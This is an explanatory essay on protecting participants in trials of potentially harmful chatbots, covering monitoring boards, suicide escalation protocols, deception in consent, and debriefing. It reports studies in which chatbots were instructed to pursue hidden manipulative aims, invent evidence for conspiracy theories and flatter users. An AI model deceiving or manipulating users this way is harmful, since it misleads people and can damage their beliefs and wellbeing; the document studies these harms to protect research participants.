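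### Harms too rare to appear

No stopping rule can detect a harm that is too rare to occur in the trial. A simple calculation shows how much risk could remain. If each person has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

*highest plausible rate after no events ≈ 3 ÷ n*

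If 2,000 people use a chatbot and none has a psychiatric crisis, the true rate could still be about 0.15%. Among a million users with the same exposure, that would mean 1,500 crises. The *n* in the formula includes only people who received the suspect chatbot. In the earlier example, that was 1,000 people, so the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

A single case is sometimes enough for a board to suspect that an intervention caused harm. The FDA's guidance gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that is so rare without drugs that one case is reason to suspect the drug. A suicide attempt is harder to attribute because it can have many causes. But chatbot trials have an advantage over drug trials because investigators can keep a transcript. If a chatbot told someone to stop taking their medication and the person did so the same evening, a board would not need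 to wait for a second case.

### How chatbot trials have monitored harm

It is hard to say how often chatbot trials have had a board. The registry ClinicalTrials.gov has a field for this, but it is optional, so a blank does not mean there was no board.

Reviews of published studies suggest that formal monitoring is uncommon. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 studies of chatbots for mental health support. Only two reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined "adverse event". Some teams may have done more than they reported, and many of the studies were early prototype tests. Still, these chatbots were for people with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders, where one would expect the most careful monitoring.

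The two studies that did monitor adverse events show why a definition matters. In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, the team had to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice, 13 times, and Olisaeloka and colleagues describe these as adverse events. A trial of the mental health chatbot Woebot recorded undesirable responses separately from adverse events, so a board comparing the two trials' adverse event totals would be comparing different things.

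*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the Woebot trial, in which the company that makes Woebot gave 81 people a version that used generative AI and 79 people a version that followed fixed rules, for two weeks. The team had guidelines for stopping the trial if its conduct led to a serious safety event, but it planned no interim analyses, and the paper's description of the methods does not mention a monitoring board.

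After the trial, team members read all 2,207 AI-generated responses. None broke the rules the team had set, such as not giving medical advice. Four were undesirable in other ways. Three were replies in Spanish to someone who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, the chatbot told a person with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

The results are reassuring about this version of Woebot, which had several layers of filters. But the team reviewed the responses only after everyone had finished, when it was too late to protect participants from anything the filters had missed. There were no serious adverse events, but because only 81 people used the generative version, the true rate could be as high as about 3.7%, by the rule of three.

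### What to count and when to measure it

The plan for a chatbot trial needs to distinguish between harm to a participant and bad behavior by the chatbot. Dangerous advice is worth recording even if nobody follows it, because the next person might. A board could count:

- deaths, suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies;
- depression or anxiety scores that worsen by a specified amount;
- messages in which the chatbot encourages self-harm, endorses a delusion or gives dangerous medical advice;
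- use that exceeds a specified number of hours or regularly replaces sleep;
- participants who leave the trial because of distress.

A stopping rule should use only one or two outcomes, since testing many increases false alarms, just as checking the data many times does. The board can still review the other outcomes and use its judgment. The National Institute of Nursing Research (NINR) requires trial plans to include a definition of adverse events and, where applicable, the number and type that would halt enrollment.

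The timing of measurements also limits what a board can do. Costello and colleagues measured people's belief in a conspiracy theory before and after a single conversation. Each participant's exposure was over before there was a result, so a board could have protected only people who had not started yet. The same problem arises in a month-long trial if everyone starts together and fills in questionnaires only on the first and last days. The board would have no interim results to which it could apply a stopping rule.

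Investigators can avoid this by asking participants a few questions about mood every week. Kirk and colleagues asked how engaging people found the chatbot throughout their four-week trial, so they could have made some comparisons between arms before the end. But frequent questions can be tiresome, and the people doing worst may be the first to stop answering, so a board should also check whether more people are dropping out of one arm than the other.

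Software can count worrying messages in each arm's transcripts every day without asking participants anything. The Woebot trial had a classifier that checked each message from users for language suggesting that they might hurt themselves or others. An independent statistician could compare such counts between arms during a trial, although a classifier will miss people who do not write about their distress.

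### Keeping the chatbot the same

If a supplier changes the model during a trial, the board may misread the results. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2, a newer model from the same company, almost always refused. If the company had switched models halfway through a trial, most people who joined later would have talked to a chatbot that refused to mislead them. The average effect would have fallen, and a board unaware of the change might have concluded that its early concerns were unfounded.

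The usual solution is to freeze the model version before the trial starts. *An LLM-supported just-in-time adaptive intervention delivered by a socially assistive robot* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually thorough plan for this. In the trial, a robot will guide 63 older adults with mild cognitive impairment through memory and attention exercises, while another 63 do exercises on a tablet or computer. A language model writes the robot's encouraging remarks, but fixed rules decide what the robot does.

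Before assigning participants to trial arms, the team will freeze the model, its prompts, the exercises and the decision rules, and record the model's exact identifier, supplier and release date. Any later change will need a formal amendment to the trial plan, and the team will log the reason for the change, the results of tests on the new version and the possible effect on the trial.

The plan also has rules for ending a session if a participant becomes distressed or asks to stop. It doesn't mention an independent board, although the trial involves a vulnerable group and lasts 24 weeks for each participant. The research team itself will review every flagged session and at least 10% of each facilitator's sessions every month.

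Freezing a model is harder when an outside company controls it. Yan and colleagues expect to recruit until September 2027, so the last participants would finish their sessions around March 2028. The team would need access to the same model for about a year and a half, and the supplier might withdraw it during that time. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running their own copy of a model, but investigators cannot do that with most of the popular commercial chatbots.

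If the supplier changes the model during the trial, the investigators should record the date, tell the board and pause enrollment until they have tested the new version. The statistician can then analyze the results from before and after the change separately, though each analysis will include fewer people and so provide weaker evidence.

Freezing a model can also create an ethical problem. Suppose the supplier discovers that a chatbot handles conversations about suicide badly and releases a safer version. Keeping the old version would make the results easier to interpret, but participants would be using a chatbot with a known defect. The FDA's guidance allows boards to consider new information from outside a trial, and the supplier's discovery seems a clear case for doing so. For a defect this serious, the investigators should adopt the safer version or stop the trial, even if that spoils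 the comparison.

### When a full board is too much

Setting up a monitoring board means finding five or more independent experts, writing a charter and arranging meetings, which takes time and money. That effort would be hard to justify for a study in which people talk with a mildly flattering chatbot for ten minutes. The board might also achieve nothing, because an online study can recruit everyone it needs before the board has time to meet. The FDA says a board may be impractical and of little value when enrollment is quick and follow-up is short. The National Cancer Institute once required boards for all its randomized Phase III trials but later dropped the blanket requirement for low-risk behavioral and nutritional ones.

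A data safety monitoring board has several lighter alternatives. For a short, low-risk study, the lead investigator can monitor safety alone, using a written list of events that would halt it. When more is at stake, NINR also accepts an independent safety monitor, who can be a single qualified person outside the team, or a small committee. NIMH recommends an independent monitor for riskier trials in which the lead investigator doesn't know who is in which arm.

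Investigators can also enroll participants in stages. They could let the first 100 finish and have an independent reviewer check the results by arm before admitting the next 500. The FDA suggests a similar pause before increasing the dose in short drug trials. Staged enrollment would have suited Costello and colleagues' experiments, where the main safety question was whether the correction at the end would work. If the correction had failed for the first 100 people, the team could have stopped before misleading thousands more.

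A full board is easier to justify for a trial that gives a chatbot to people with serious depression for several months. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial of sycophancy is an intermediate case. An independent statistician and a clinician who compared the arms weekly and could pause the trial would probably have provided most of the protection of a board with much less work.

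## Escalation protocols for participants in danger

An escalation protocol is a fixed set of steps for noticing that a participant is in danger and putting them in contact with a human who can help. A monitoring board can recommend stopping a whole trial, but it meets only at intervals and mostly looks at totals for each arm, so it can't be relied on to notice and contact a participant who tells a chatbot that they want to die.

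### The steps in the Sona study

Glasner and colleagues describe such a protocol in unusual detail in their study of Sona, the mental health chatbot whose trial was exempt from full ethics review. They tried it on 624 people in April 2026 (phase 1) and, with some changes, on 650 others in July (phase 2). The steps were:

1. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its ninth item asks how often in the past two weeks they have thought of hurting themselves or that they would be better off dead, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Any score above 0 triggered an alert. In phase 2, a language model also read each transcript after the conversation ended and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others.
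2. The alert went to the clinical team's Slack channel, and the first clinician available claimed the case by posting an emoji of a pair of eyes. Participants whose questionnaire had triggered the alert saw a message with crisis line numbers, which told them that someone would contact them.
3. The clinician phoned. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed a list of crisis services, and the team called up to three more times over the next three days. In phase 2 the team also sent text messages.
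4. Once in contact, the clinician asked four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answered yes to any of them got a fifth question, about whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now. A yes to any question led to a longer assessment and, if needed, a safety plan, which typically lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.
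5. If someone was in immediate danger, the clinician tried to keep them on the phone while a colleague called their emergency contact. The team could arrange transport to an emergency department or ask local services to check on the person.
6. Clinicians recorded every attempt and its outcome, and received reminders until they had done so. Participants filled in the questionnaire again after 30 days, and a new positive answer restarted the process.

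| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People the clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who answered the suicide questions | 22 | 53 |
| People in immediate danger | 0 | 1 |

The clinicians usually responded quickly, but they never reached most of the people they tried to help. The average delay for phase 2 covers only 91 of 284 alerts, because the team could not calculate the delay for the rest.

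In phase 1, 48 of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona, and together they had 444. That may be harmless, or even good, if the chatbot is helpful. But in a trial of a chatbot that investigators suspect of causing harm, people who might be suicidal would still be exposed to it.

The team almost missed the one person it found to be in immediate danger. This participant triggered an alert at the start of the study but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the participant triggered another alert and replied to a text. The participant described concrete plans for suicide but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited the participant, who denied intending to die and did not go to the hospital.

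The authors work for Sona's maker, and their study had no control group. It shows that a team can run such a protocol, but not that the protocol prevents harm. Among people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again after 30 days, about half no longer reported any, but that might have happened without the phone calls.

### Therabot and a pilot with no emergencies

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, with 106 assigned to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, in addition to making the 13 corrections of inappropriate responses mentioned earlier.

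Unlike Sona's classifier, Therabot's worked during the conversation. Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when it detected high-risk content, a flashing button offered a direct connection to emergency services or a crisis line, and a staff member called or texted the participant. The chatbot continued the conversation in the meantime. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, feared that cutting people off could do serious harm, and preferred that they keep using a tool they were already willing to use.

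The 15 interventions do not show whether Therabot made people more or less likely to become suicidal, because people on the waiting list had no conversations for staff to monitor. NIMH's *Conducting Research with Participants at Elevated Risk for Suicide* warns of this bias, which arises because an arm with more contact offers more chances to detect risk. To compare arms fairly, investigators need to check both for danger in the same way, for example with the same weekly questionnaire.

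*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller pilot in which 125 people had access to a chatbot for two weeks. Ten of them (8%) triggered an alert. Clinicians read every flagged transcript within two hours and decided that nobody needed a call. Some alerts were about the death of a loved one or a fear of death during panic attacks.

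This is partly because the team, who work for the chatbot's developer, had excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, a serious mental illness or a current therapist. They had also deliberately made the classifier very sensitive. In phase 2 of the Sona study, 26.5% of participants triggered an alert, but its team had sought out people with symptoms. Alert rates therefore reflect who took part and what counted as an alert more than how dangerous a chatbot is.

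### Missed cases and false alarms

A team that lowers its alert threshold will miss fewer people in danger but raise more false alarms. Glasner and colleagues tested their classifier on conversations that clinical experts had labeled. It flagged all 58 that showed active suicidal thoughts and two of the 309 that showed no sign of a crisis.

Even such an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose participants have 10,000 conversations, of which 10 involve active suicidal thoughts:

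*true alerts = 10 × 100% = 10*

*false alerts = 9,990 × (2 ÷ 309) ≈ 65*

Only about one alert in seven or eight would be genuine. In practice the share could be lower, because the comparison set left out ambiguous conversations. The classifier might also miss some real cases, since a test with only 58 examples can't rule out a miss rate as high as about 6%.

False alarms can do harm, because unwanted calls can lead people to hide how they feel. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Knorr and Ammerman, 2025) studied 94 people with recent suicidal thoughts who answered short surveys three times a day for a month. The research team phoned participants who rated their suicidal thoughts moderately high. Of the 81 people who remembered having such thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden or understated them at least once.

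People who considered underreporting suicidal thoughts most often said they did not want researchers to contact them. About half feared a visit from emergency services, although the researchers never had to request one. Glasner and colleagues suspect that some of their participants also underreported suicidal thoughts, since the app had told them that a clinician might call. Investigators can't solve this by keeping the possibility of a call secret, because people need to know about it before they agree to take part.

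A sensible compromise is to match the response to the danger. *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020) surveyed a panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. Most thought an automated message with crisis contacts was enough for someone at low or moderate risk, while 94% wanted a person to contact anyone at high risk. Glasner and colleagues similarly suggest that Sona ask the more specific suicide questions on screen first, with immediate calls only to those in acute danger, but they caution that researchers would have to evaluate this approach before relying on it.

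A team can also avoid alerts by not asking about suicide. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, measured depression with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the item on suicidal thoughts. Its team did, however, include a clinical psychologist who could advise on participants' welfare. Leaving out the question is hard to defend in a long trial of a suspected harm. According to the evidence summarized in *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults*, questions about suicide very rarely cause distress, and suicidal people are more likely to feel relieved that someone asked.

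Other safeguards depend on the participant, like Kirk and colleagues' button for reporting harm, or on the chatbot itself. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of everyday stress, instructed both its chatbots to stop coaching and encourage participants to seek help if they mentioned self-harm, violence or a medical emergency. Such instructions are a useful addition, but they would be a poor main safeguard in a trial where the chatbot's behavior is the suspected danger, because a chatbot told to agree with its user might agree that there is no point in calling anyone. Separate software should therefore detect signs that a participant is in danger.

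### Nights, weekends and people nobody can reach

In phase 1 of the Sona study, clinicians were on duty from 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. on weekdays, about a third of the week, so the researchers offered the questionnaire only during those hours. In phase 2, clinicians were on duty around the clock on weekdays, but not on weekends.

Participants can be in crisis at any time, including when no questionnaire is scheduled. In phase 2, three of the 234 alerts from questionnaires came on a weekend, compared with eight of the 50 from conversations. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that use of Therabot sometimes rose in the middle of the night.

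Most of Nock and colleagues' panel thought researchers should respond to imminent risk within 12 hours, which a small team could do without overnight staffing. Some chatbot studies have had much longer gaps between human checks. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, researchers reviewed anonymized transcripts twice a week, so a message that the automated safeguards missed could have gone unread for days.

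Universities that can't staff a night shift could arrange for a crisis service to take over. NIMH describes "warm transfers," in which a research team member stays on the phone while connecting the participant to a crisis line. Investigators could also switch the chatbot off at night, but that would remove the late conversations in which lonely people may be most likely to become attached to it.

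Anonymous participants are harder to help. Many people join online studies under an ID number, and some researchers never ask for a name. *Study Protocol for an Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* describes one such study, on suicidal thoughts. Nock and colleagues' panel accepted automated referrals for anonymous participants, but it was considering studies that monitor people, not studies that expose them to something harmful. Investigators who put participants at risk have a stronger duty to be able to contact them.

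Researchers may not need to know who participants are to get help for those in danger. *Reducing suicidal thoughts in the Australian general population through web-based self-help* describes a plan for each participant to get a code from a 24-hour crisis service before enrolling. If someone's answers showed high risk, the researchers could give the service that code without learning the person's name. A chatbot trial could use the same arrangement, although a transcript may still reveal who someone is.

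Even when investigators have contact details, using them can invade someone's privacy. Several of the seven Sona participants who gave interviews, including some who remembered the warning, were surprised that a person had contacted them. One was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' phone numbers to a stranger who had called unexpectedly. Another suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, to explain that someone might call.

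Sending the police is the most serious intrusion. Nock and colleagues' panel split evenly on whether researchers should call 911 to request a welfare check for someone at high risk. Some members considered it a last resort, partly because US police are more likely to use force against people from racial and ethnic minorities. Participants should know before they enroll whether researchers might call the police.

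### When helping someone changes the result

In a trial of harmful AI behavior, intervening to protect a participant also interferes with the harm the investigators are trying to measure. If they call someone a chatbot has made miserable, the call may make that person feel better, and the chatbot will look less harmful than it was.

Some researchers intervene only for certain kinds of harm. In *Collective Voice* (2025), two researchers read conversations between chatbots and people with eating disorders every day for 20 days. They were ready to step in if a chatbot produced life-threatening content or encouraged self-harm, but neither happened. They left misinformation uncorrected until the final interviews to see how people dealt with it. This was risky, since false information about food could harm someone with an eating disorder well within 20 days.

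*Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* gives a better reason for not intervening. If researchers who study self-injury contacted participants after every episode, they would defeat the purpose of the study and might discourage people from reporting. They could still contact someone who reported strong suicidal intent, because that would not compromise the measurement of self-injury. But this solution is not available when the trial is meant to measure the dangerous outcome itself.

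It is unclear how much a single call changes. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, people who had unusually strong suicidal thoughts scored 0.27 points lower (on a scale from 4 to 20) on the next survey if a researcher had spoken to them in between. The difference is small, and the researchers did not randomize the calls. Taking away the chatbot or arranging treatment could have a much larger effect.

Drug trials have the same problem. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, 2025) discusses a diabetes trial in which patients could receive extra medication if their blood sugar was poorly controlled. More patients in the placebo group needed it, which would tend to make the drug look less effective than it was.

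The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls such events "intercurrent events" and recommends deciding how to handle them before a trial begins. To see why the choice matters, suppose 1,000 people get a flattering chatbot and 1,000 get a neutral one. During the trial, 60 people in the flattering arm and 30 in the neutral arm become severely depressed. Clinicians find and help half of the depressed people in each arm, and everyone they help recovers by the end of the trial.

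| What the investigators count | Flattering arm | Neutral arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depression at the end, among everyone assigned to the arm | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| The same, leaving out the people whom clinicians helped | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.6 points |
| Severe depression at the end or a confirmed escalation | 6.0% | 3.0% | 3.0 points |

The first row measures the effect of a chatbot with clinicians on call. It keeps the randomized groups intact, so the comparison is fair, but most chatbot users don't have clinicians on call. Excluding the people who got help, as in the second row, is worse because it removes many of those who were harmed and breaks up the randomized groups.

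The third row comes closest to showing what the chatbot would do on its own, because it counts an escalation as a bad outcome. But a flattering chatbot might lead people to talk more about their feelings, which would trigger more alerts without putting more people in danger. The investigators should therefore count only cases confirmed by a clinician, ideally one who doesn't know which chatbot the person had. They could report the first and third results together, along with the number of escalations in each arm.

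Statisticians can also estimate what would have happened if nobody had received help. The FDA accepts that this estimate can be important when investigators must offer extra treatment for ethical reasons. But the estimate depends on assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

If a participant is in danger, investigators should usually end their exposure without removing them from the study. The FDA distinguishes between stopping a treatment and withdrawing from a trial, and a participant who stops using the chatbot can still answer questionnaires. Nock and colleagues' panel advised against removing people from monitoring studies for being at high risk, because they are the people researchers most need to understand.

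Jacobson's worry about cutting people off from a chatbot still applies, especially if someone has become attached to it, but his argument was about a chatbot built to help. If the trial's chatbot may be making someone worse, the investigators could offer a neutral version instead of ending that person's access. NIMH also points out that researchers have a conflict of interest when they could lose a participant by acknowledging that the person is getting worse. An independent clinician should therefore make the decision or review it.

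### Distress that began before the trial

Many people who need help during a chatbot trial were already struggling when they joined, like the Sona participants who reported suicidal thoughts on the first questionnaire. Random assignment should keep them from biasing a comparison between arms, but it is harder to decide what the investigators owe them.

One view is that researchers owe participants in danger only information. *SIMON*, a study that monitors suicidal thoughts, repeatedly gives participants helpline details but does not respond to their answers in real time. It notes that experts disagree on how to determine someone's current level of risk, and that its app uploads data only when a phone has Wi-Fi. This approach is easier to defend when researchers are only observing, because participants are probably no worse off than they would have been outside the study.

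Investigators who give people a potentially harmful chatbot should help a participant in distress without waiting to establish the cause. Even if the trial did not cause the distress, the chatbot may soon make it worse. The investigators have also asked about the distress, so they may be the only people who know about it. They should help people in the comparison arm just as readily.

The duty to help participants in danger extends to people excluded from a trial. In *Cerina*, a trial of an anxiety app for students, the researchers excluded 26 students who reported suicidal thoughts but referred them to the university's well-being team, which called them. Seven began working with the team, ten did not need support, seven did not respond and two already had help elsewhere.

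The duty has limits, since a research team cannot provide therapy to every participant. It can assess the danger, connect people with care and, as NIMH recommends, make sure that nobody who needs care is abandoned when the study ends. Most of the Sona participants whom clinicians reached were already receiving mental health care. Glasner and colleagues suggest that involving a person's existing provider, when that is safe, may be better than calling emergency services.

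In a trial of harmful AI behavior, a clinician should also speak with anyone who reports suicidal thoughts before that person is assigned a chatbot. Anyone the clinician can't reach should not start the trial. At the contact rate in phase 1 of the Sona study, this rule would exclude about 70% of the people who triggered an alert, so the trial would provide little evidence of how the chatbot affects them.

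## Deception, debriefing and follow-up

Telling participants everything about a chatbot trial in advance can bias its results, so investigators often withhold some details. Afterward, they owe participants an explanation and, as far as possible, a remedy for any harm the chatbot caused them.

### What participants know beforehand

Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a teaching page on research ethics, distinguishes concealing information from participants from misinforming them. It also matters whether participants agreed to this in advance. There are three main possibilities:

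- With incomplete disclosure, investigators leave something out but say nothing false. For example, they might describe a study of loneliness as a study of conversations with AI.
- With authorized deception, investigators warn people that something about the study will mislead them, without saying what, and people agree to take part anyway.
- With undisclosed deception, investigators mislead people who have had no such warning. In the University of Zurich experiment, the Reddit users had not even agreed to be in a study.

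The American Psychological Association (APA) sets conditions for deception in its ethics code. Psychologists may deceive participants only if they meet all of them:

- The study's likely scientific, educational or applied value is significant enough to justify the deception.
- No effective method without deception is feasible.
- They do not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
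- They explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends.
- They let participants withdraw their data.

These conditions may change, because the APA is revising the code. Public comment ended in March 2025, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

The condition about distress applies no matter how useful the study would be. Psychologists could not secretly give people a chatbot they expected to drive some of them to despair, even if the results might save lives. The condition is less clear about milder harms, such as growing dependent on a chatbot or becoming less willing to apologize to a friend.

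Whether deception is necessary depends on the research question. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative chatbot reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and chatbots that pretended to have authority, but they often saw flattery and politeness as ordinary chatbot behavior. This design can show which tactics people notice without manipulating them, but it can't measure how far a tactic would change their own beliefs.

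### A chatbot with a hidden incentive

Investigators who want to measure that change usually have to hide something from participants. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. The researchers randomly assigned them to six versions of the chatbot, four of which had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Two of the four had a harmful aim, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or selling them something, and the other two had an aim meant to benefit the user.

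Before and after the conversation, participants used a 0-to-100 scale to rate a related belief, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even if the investments are risky. Across all six versions, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief.

The team describes this as authorized deception, but it is closer to incomplete disclosure followed by deception. The consent form said only that the researchers would not describe every detail in advance and would explain more at the end. It warned of "mild persuasive language", but not that the chatbot might work against the user. The form might still satisfy the Common Rule, whose looser wording also covers people who agree to be unaware of the study's nature or purpose. Even so, a person about to discuss investing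 with a chatbot would probably want to know that it might give bad advice on purpose.

A clearer consent form could have told participants that the chatbot might try to mislead them and that the researchers would correct anything false before they left. This warning might have made participants more suspicious and reduced the effect. Investigators could test this by randomly giving some participants the clearer form. If the results barely differed, they would have little reason to use the vaguer one.

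### What a debriefing is for

A debriefing should tell participants what happened and why, undo the effects as far as possible, and let people withdraw their data. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a definition that covers the first two aims, increasing participants' understanding and removing "possible harmful effects of deception." The APA's code requires psychologists who become aware of harm to participants to take reasonable steps to minimize it.

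A debriefing can achieve one of these purposes without achieving another. Shen and colleagues told all participants about the hidden aims and asked them to judge how wrong these were, but did not ask them to rate their original beliefs again. Someone whom the chatbot had persuaded to favor risky investments learned of its hidden aim, but might still have found its arguments convincing.

The offer to withdraw data matters most when people did not consent to a study, because it is the only choice they get about the research. Discussing the Zurich experiment in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst said that researchers who study people without consent must inform them as soon as possible, explain why, and give them a chance to keep their data out of the study. Withdrawal is still a poor substitute for consent, because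 it cannot undo what people experienced.

Sometimes investigators can't fully honor a request to withdraw data. Shen and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw their data at any point, but also that the team would share the data, without names, with other researchers. The dataset is now online, so the team can delete someone's conversation from its own copy but not from copies that others have already downloaded. Investigators could avoid this by waiting a few weeks after the debriefing before they release any data, and telling participants the deadline for withdrawing.

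Withdrawals can also hide harm. Suppose 1,000 people use a suspect chatbot and 1,000 use a neutral one, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second become severely distressed. If 20 of the 60 are angry enough to withdraw their data, the remaining results are:

*suspect chatbot: 40 ÷ 980 ≈ 4.1%*

*neutral chatbot: 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3.0%*

The apparent difference falls from three percentage points to about one. Investigators should still respect these withdrawals but report how many occurred in each arm.

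### Beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

The classic reason to doubt debriefings comes from *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975). In two experiments, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave them false feedback about how well they had done, and later explained that the feedback had nothing to do with their performance.

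Participants understood and accepted this explanation, but the feedback continued to affect how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, other students who watched the session and overheard the debriefing also held on to their first impressions of the participant. Participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves only if the researchers also explained how such impressions can persist.

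Some of the same psychologists later found that beliefs about the world can also persist in this way. They gave each person two invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Many still believed in the link after learning that the cases were fictitious, and explaining the link seemed to make the belief more durable. This is a concern for chatbot trials because a conversation encourages people to supply their own reasons. A debriefing that discredits only what the chatbot wrote may leave those reasons in place.

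### Correcting belief in conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran the best direct test of a debriefing after a harmful chatbot conversation. In four studies with 3,996 Americans, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The team then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. The team allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in every study except the third.

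Everyone whose chatbot had argued for the theory then went through a debriefing in two stages:

1. They read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims.
2. They talked with a second chatbot. It had the whole earlier conversation, including the first chatbot's instructions, and its task was to find and rebut each false claim.

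Participants then rated their belief a third time. The first study used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The table shows the average changes in their ratings, in points.

| | Study 1 (1,092 people) | Study 2 (814 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After a chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Further change after the debriefing | −19.2 | −15.4 |
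| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After a chatbot argued against the theory (no debriefing) | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The first three rows do not add up exactly because the team adjusted some of the figures for people's starting beliefs.

In both studies, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. One participant in the second study was initially 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after the first chatbot invented evidence for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

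The correction also worked in the fourth study, which used newer models from four companies. Three of these models had increased belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory.

After the correction, misled participants in the first study believed the theory about six points less than when they started, but belief fell by about 12 points among people who had talked only with a chatbot that argued against the theory. In the second study, the two groups differed by nearly ten points. Participants assigned the misleading chatbot were therefore no worse off than before, but they benefited less from taking part. That seems acceptable, since investigators have a clearer duty to return people to their starting point than to improve on it.

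These results look much better than those of Ross and colleagues, perhaps because the second chatbot answered particular claims instead of only saying that the evidence was unreliable. It may also have helped that participants started out unsure and had held their stronger belief for only a few minutes. Everyone who received the correction got both the written notice and the second conversation, so we can't tell how much the conversation contributed. A trial that gave some people only the notice would show whether investigators could use a simpler debriefing.

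The success may not carry over to flattery. A chatbot can point to evidence about the trails that aircraft leave, but if an earlier chatbot told someone they were right in an argument with their sister, there may be no comparable evidence that they were wrong. The debriefing can reveal that the chatbot would have agreed with anything, but the person may still feel vindicated, much as the students in the 1975 experiments continued to believe they were good or bad at judging suicide notes.

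### What the correction may have missed

Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction and did not report a later check. Three of the same researchers published evidence in 2024 that conversations with AI can durably reduce conspiracy beliefs, but those conversations did not come right after another chatbot had made a persuasive case for the belief. Weeks later, people might remember a striking piece of invented evidence and forget that it was false.

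The timing may also have made the correction look more effective than it was. Participants had just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such guesses have little effect in online experiments. A follow-up a month later, presented as a separate survey, would be a stronger test, although presenting it that way would be another small deception.

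In the first study, the first conversation also increased belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed. Trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had argued for the theory, compared with 0.37 among those whose chatbot had argued against it. The team measured both outcomes before and after the first conversation, but after the debriefing it measured only belief in the original theory, so nobody knows whether the correction reversed these effects. Learning that a chatbot had lied might reduce trust in AI, but a helpful correction from another chatbot might restore it.

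A correction aimed at false claims may also miss true claims that mislead. In the third study, a chatbot instructed to use only accurate information still increased belief by about 4.6 points on average. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of conversations increased belief by about 11 points. A chatbot can do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The debriefing should also explain what the first chatbot left out.

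Some people will also leave before the debriefing. Costello and colleagues report that dropout after random assignment did not differ between the arms, which reduces the risk of a biased comparison. But someone who closes the browser after the first conversation may be more convinced of a conspiracy theory than before and never learn that the evidence was invented. The paper does not describe any attempt to reach these people.

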